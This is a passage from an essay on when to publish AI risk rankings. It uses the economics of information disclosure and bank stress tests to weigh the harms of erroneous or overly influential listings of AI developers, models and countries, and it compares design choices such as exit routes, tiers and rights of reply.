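| 5% | 9 | 9.5 | 49% | $63 million | $190 million |
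| 10% | 9 | 19 | 32% | $127 million | $380 million |

A supporter of the list could reply that these sums are small compared with a catastrophe. If listing a dangerous developer removes a 1% chance of $100 billion in damage, each true entry is worth $1 billion, and even the worst test in the table is good enough. This is a strong reply if the 1% estimate is right, but nobody can check such an estimate for years, so the same reasoning would justify almost any list.

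The table also overstates the loss to society, because customers who leave a harmless developer usually buy from a competitor. *Should Banks' Stress Test Results be Disclosed?* (Goldstein and Sapra, 2013) makes a similar point about companies whose secrets leak to rivals. Employees who lose their jobs and customers who have to switch are still worse off.

The easiest remedy is to retest the flagged developers before publishing. If the second test has the same error rates as the first and its mistakes are independent, the list shrinks to about 8.1 dangerous developers and 0.5 harmless ones, so 94% of its entries are correct. However, the assessor also misses about one more dangerous developer. If both tests rely on the same documents, they will probably make the same mistakes, and the second will achieve little.

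Accurate entries in a ranking may still tell readers nothing new. Since the 2008 financial crisis, regulators have published the results of bank stress tests, which estimate whether each bank would survive a severe recession. Heitz and Wheeler cite six studies of how share prices reacted to American and European tests, and the studies disagree about whether the results were news to investors. Goldstein and Sapra argue that publication has another benefit, because it makes it harder for regulators to hide bad news about the banks they supervise. They credit much of the success of the first American test, in 2009, to regulators announcing in advance what banks needed in order to pass and what would happen to those that failed. The 2010 European test lacked the credibility that this gave the American one.

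### News that arrives before the insurance

Publishing an accurate list of facts that nobody knew can also leave people worse off. Hirshleifer (1971) explains why in *The Private and Social Value of Information*. Suppose ten AI companies know that one of them has a flaw that will cost it $100 million, but they don't know which one.

1. The companies can agree to share the loss equally, whoever turns out to have the flaw. Each then loses a certain $10 million instead of running a one-in-ten chance of losing $100 million, which a cautious company will prefer.
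2. Before they sign, an assessor publishes the name of the company with the flaw.
3. The other nine no longer have any reason to sign, so the named company bears the whole loss.
4. The total loss is still $100 million, but nobody has had any insurance.

All ten would have voted beforehand against releasing the news. Hirshleifer concludes that a community of cautious traders would pay a knowledgeable outsider not to reveal such news before they trade.

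The paper also shows the limits of this argument. Publication does no harm if the companies have already signed, and people can often do something useful with the news. For example, if the named company can fix its flaw for $40 million, publication lowers each company's expected loss from $10 million to $4 million, and only a very cautious company would still prefer silence.

Goldstein and Leitner (2018), in *Stress tests and information disclosure*, apply this to banks. In their model a bank suffers an extra loss, perhaps because depositors run, if its assets end up worth less than 1. Luck affects every bank's final value, so even a bank that expects 1.2 would like to swap its risky assets for a fixed sum of at least 1. The regulator knows each bank's expected value, but the market knows only the average. Here is an invented example with five banks:

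| | Good times | Bad times |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Expected values | 1.3, 1.2, 1.1, 0.9, 0.8 | 1.2, 1.1, 0.9, 0.8, 0.6 |
| Average | 1.06 | 0.92 |
| Banks that can secure 1 if the regulator publishes nothing | 5 | 0 |
| Banks that can secure 1 if it publishes every value | 3 | 2 |
| Banks that can secure 1 if it names only the weakest | 4 | 4 |

In good times, the five banks' average asset value is above 1, so they can pool their assets and all be safe. Publishing every value would exclude the two weakest from the pool. In bad times, nobody will insure an average bank, so publishing nothing protects none of them. If the regulator names only the weakest, the other four average exactly 1 and can insure each other.

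The best policy is more complicated if banks know their own strength, because the strongest may refuse to join the pool unless the regulator reveals more. Goldstein and Leitner find that, depending on the conditions, the regulator should publish everything, nothing, or only which banks are above certain cutoffs.

This warning applies only partly to AI. A strong bank's money can make a weak one safer, but grouping a dangerous developer with nine careful ones doesn't make its model less dangerous. Keeping a ranking secret could protect AI companies' insurance and loans, or a country's borrowing, but it wouldn't prevent the accidents whose risk it measures. It would also make careful companies share the financial cost of careless ones' risks, which weakens everyone's reason to be careful.

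### Too much weight on what everyone can see

A different problem arises when readers care about each other's reactions. Morris and Shin (2002), in *Social Value of Public Information*, modelled people who want to act correctly but also want to act like everyone else. Take many lenders who are deciding how much to lend to an AI company:

1. Each lender has made a private estimate of the company's risk, and all of them can see a published grade. Both contain errors.
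2. A lender who cared only about the truth would weight the two according to their accuracy.
3. But the grade is also the best clue to what other lenders will do, because they have all seen it. A lender who wants to match them gives it extra weight.
4. The others reason in the same way, so matching them means moving even closer to the grade.
5. Any error in the grade now affects every loan more than it should.

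The weight on the grade is

A / (A + (1 − r) × B)

where A is the accuracy of the grade, B is the accuracy of a lender's own estimate, and r, between 0 and 1, is how much a lender cares about matching the others. (Accuracy here means one divided by the variance of the errors.) If the grade and the private estimate are equally accurate, a lender with r = 0 gives the grade a weight of 50%. With r = 0.75, the weight is 1 / (1 + 0.25), or 80%.

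The next table shows results for r = 0.75. The last column is the average squared error of lenders' decisions, scaled to equal 1 when no grade is published.

| Accuracy of the grade, compared with a lender's own estimate | Weight that lenders give the grade | Weight that its accuracy justifies | Error of lenders' decisions |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| No grade | – | – | 1.00 |
| One-eighth | 33% | 11% | 1.33 |
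| One-quarter | 50% | 20% | 1.25 |
| Half | 67% | 33% | 1.00 |
| Equal | 80% | 50% | 0.68 |
| Double | 89% | 67% | 0.41 |

A poor grade is worse than none, even though lenders are acting rationally. Many readers took this as an argument for secrecy, especially at central banks.

Svensson (2006), in *Social Value of Public Information*, a comment on Morris and Shin's paper, argues that their model mostly supports publication. Making the public signal more accurate does harm only if it is less than one-eighth as accurate as each person's own information. The harmful range is widest when r, the weight people place on matching others' actions, is 0.75. Publishing a signal at least as accurate as people's own information is always better than publishing nothing. Central banks spend far more on research than any one trader, so their forecasts should easily meet that standard.

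Morris, Shin and Tong's *Social Value of Public Information*, a reply published with Svensson's comment, accepts these conclusions. It adds that when people care mostly about matching each other, a grade must be quite accurate for publishing it to be better than silence. With r = 0.95, the grade must be at least 90% as accurate as a reader's own information.

Svensson's point about resources isn't decisive for AI lists, because a non-profit that reads public documents may know less about a model than a large bank that has tested it for months. But most readers of such a list are small customers with no research of their own, and Morris and Shin find that a more accurate public signal always helps people who have no private information.

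A more worrying possibility for AI grades is that the assessor and its readers make the same mistake because they have read the same company publications. Morris, Shin and Tong give an example in which an authority can publish either of two signals. One has half the error variance of the other but shares an error with people's private information. Publishing this more accurate signal leads to worse decisions, with an average squared error of 0.39 against 0.35, though either signal is better than publishing nothing, which gives 0.50. Svensson replies that the more accurate signal leads to better decisions if the authority's information contains less of the shared error. This is a reason for AI assessors to run their own tests, which add evidence that readers don't have.

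Real people also seem to overreact less than the theory predicts. In the laboratory experiments in *Limited higher order beliefs and the welfare effects of public information* (Cornand and Heinemann, 2015), players tried to match both an unknown number and each other. They gave the public signal extra weight but mostly didn't consider that the others were doing so too. If people behave like this, better public information always improves decisions in Morris and Shin's model. However, players reasoned further ahead when only matching each other counted, which is closer to a bank run than to an ordinary purchase.

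In *Optimal Policy Intervention and the Social Value of Public Information*, James and Lawler (2007) extend the model and argue that the case for secrecy is much stronger when the authority can also act directly. A regulator that can order a developer to fix its AI model may not need to alarm the developer's customers, but the non-profit groups that grade AI companies have no such power.

With risk rankings, society often benefits when people match each other's actions. Morris and Shin assume that matching has no value for society, but *Efficient Use of Information and Social Value of Information* (Angeletos and Pavan, 2007) lets its value vary from case to case. If one chip seller refuses a dangerous buyer, a competitor can fill the order. A public ranking can make all the sellers refuse at the same time, and then the extra weight they give to public information is useful.

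### Whether the ranked improve, and who pays

A company can often improve its grade without reducing the risk, much as some law schools gamed their ranking. Leitner and Williams find in *Model Secrecy and Stress Tests* that banks game a stress test if regulators reveal the models behind it. Keeping the models secret can prevent this, but banks may then avoid socially useful investments for fear of failing. An AI company that did not know the threshold for dangerous biology capabilities might likewise cancel a harmless medical model. Regulators can correct this excess caution by making the test easier, but some disclosure may still be best.

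Goldstein and Sapra advised against giving banks the full test models, partly because every bank might then copy the regulator's view of risk, including its blind spots. The Federal Reserve has nevertheless become more open. In September 2026 it voted 6–1 to invite public comment on its scenarios and models every year and to average each bank's results over two years, according to Campbell (2026) in *Fed finalizes stress test reforms, takes comment on scenarios*. Banks had sued for more say in the process. The dissenting governor, Michael Barr, warned that the changes would significantly weaken the test, according to Bao (鲍) in *美联储6比1投票通过压力测试改革*, published on the Chinese site Wallstreetcn.

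The Fed expects its changes to halve the yearly swings in how much capital banks must hold. Averaging two years of results could do this alone. If results vary randomly around a steady level, the two-year average changes from year to year by half as much as the single results. But when a bank becomes safer, the average reflects only half of the improvement in the first year. A list that averages its grades would make fewer mistakes, but harmless or reformed companies would stay on it longer.

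Listings hurt many people who have done nothing wrong, such as families who send money to grey-listed countries. Supporters of disclosure can answer that withholding risk information also hurts innocent people. In the 2008 crisis, investors could not tell solvent banks from insolvent ones, and the panic spread to both. After a serious AI accident, customers might similarly abandon every developer unless they could identify the careful ones.

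This answer works best for lists of companies or models, where a good grade helps careful companies. A country's grade applies to all its banks and businesses, so it doesn't help anyone identify the careful ones. To limit the damage, Goldstein and Sapra also suggest publishing a credible plan for fixing the problem together with the bad news.

### Comparing design choices

| Choice | Evidence for it | Main difficulty |
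| --- | --- | --- |
| A dated exit route | Listed countries have completed action plans and changed their laws | They may improve only on paper |
| Independence from rivals and from the government of the day | Publishers with conflicts of interest have distorted credit ratings and country rankings | Every assessor needs money and access from someone |
| A few graded tiers instead of one blacklist | Theory, and the jumps in cost where rules refer to a single grade | More boundaries on which to make mistakes |
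| Published criteria | Companies disclosed more when they knew the questions | Companies can game them |
| Private notice first | Theory, and a few cases | Leaks |
| A right of reply | Arithmetic, and some mistaken listings | Delay |
| Fixed dates outside trading hours | Mostly common sense | Investors act before the date |

Giving listed parties a way off the list has the best support, although no study compares otherwise identical lists with and without one. South Africa worked its way off the grey list, while countries in the middle tier of the American chip rules had no such way off and mostly complained. A good exit route sets out what the listed party must do and when the publisher will check. The Entity List does nearly the opposite, since officials can add a name more easily than remove it.

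There is also good evidence that conflicts of interest distort grades, but it is less clear how to avoid the problem. An AI assessor funded by developers may go easy on them, one funded by a competitor has an incentive to be harsh, and a government agency's priorities can change after an election. Mixed funding and published evidence would at least make bias easier to detect.

Broad tiers reduce the damage from small errors if the consequences grow gradually. On a blacklist, a tiny error can move a company from no penalty to the full penalty. With four tiers, the same error moves it only one step, but this can happen at three boundaries instead of one. The worst arrangement is probably a detailed ranking with heavy consequences at a single cutoff, because companies just above and below it hardly differ. Goldstein and Sapra also favour broad grades, which let banks of different strength insure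 each other.

The sensible compromise is to publish the ranking's criteria but keep the test questions secret from developers. For example, a developer should know in advance that its model will be tested on whether it helps a novice make a pathogen, and that it must not.

Private notice before publication gives the assessor time to repeat the test and the developer time to fix the problem. In Ding's model of safety warnings, confidential reports to defenders also gave rivals less reason to speed up. But the Pentagon's letter to Congress about Alibaba leaked within two months, and people who know a listing is coming can sell their shares or move their money. The notice period should therefore be no longer than the repair requires.

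Cornand and Heinemann examine a related choice, permanently giving the information to only some readers. This can reduce overreaction in theory, but if people reason as they do in the experiments, full publication is better whenever the public information is more accurate than their own information.

A chance to reply should reduce errors when the accused has evidence that the assessor lacks. The Pentagon would have saved everyone money by hearing Xiaomi's objections before listing the company instead of in court afterwards. The dispute over Anthropic's label was partly about whether the company had a fair chance to respond, but the courts were deciding what the law required, not whether replies make lists more accurate.

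The Federal Reserve released this year's final stress scenarios at 4:30 p.m., half an hour after the New York stock market closed, and the EU requires similar timing for ratings of governments. Releasing after the close gives people time to read the reasons before they trade. This timing probably reduces confusion more than it reduces the eventual loss, though no study cited here measures either. A fixed procedure could also prevent accidents like the Pentagon's short-lived list of February 2026.

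### Three hypothetical lists

Suppose a testing institute wants to list the AI models that give substantial help to hackers. Other testers can repeat its experiments in days, so it can keep false entries rare. The main danger of publishing is that criminals learn which model to use and rivals learn that the developer is ahead. The institute should therefore warn the developer and cyber defenders before publishing. If the model runs only on the developer's servers, the developer can add safeguards, and the institute can then publish the problem and the fix together.

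If anyone can download a model, nobody can recall the copies, so a long delay in publishing its ranking only helps attackers who already know its weaknesses. The balance therefore favours publication, though it is hard to decide how many weeks to wait. Each entry should name the model version and test date, because a model's ranking may no longer be accurate after an update.

A non-profit that grades 20 AI companies will know less than the model testers, because it has to rely partly on what the companies disclose. Its mistakes will also do more harm, since a bad grade for a company affects all its products, including the safe ones. If the company depends on short-term loans, its lenders may start to react to each other's decisions as well as to the grade.

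A non-profit that ranks companies by AI risk should let them reply before publication, take no money from them or their competitors, and grade specific conduct instead of giving a single verdict. If it reports that a company promised to publish its safety tests and did not, anyone can check the claim, and the company can remedy the failure in a day. Readers can't check a label like "dangerous company" in the same way, and the company can't quickly remedy it. There is a good case for publishing the specific claim even if readers react strongly, but publishing the overall verdict would require evidence that the non-profit probably doesn't have.

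Suppose an international body wants to list countries whose governments fail to stop the smuggling of AI chips. It could give them a clear way off the list, because a government can pass an export law, hire inspectors and invite the assessors back. But the listing would mostly hurt residents and companies that had no part in the smuggling, and a powerful country might retaliate. The body should start with a private assessment and a plan with deadlines, and publish a country's name only if its government refuses the plan or misses the deadlines.

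The prospect of being listed may prompt much of the reform, as it seems to have done in South Africa. The listing body could also exempt countries whose chip trade is too small to matter, much as the FATF now gives less priority to the poorest countries. A listing is hardest to justify for a poor country that wants to comply but can't afford inspectors, because the country would lose money and smuggling would be no harder. The listing body would do better to pay for the inspectors.
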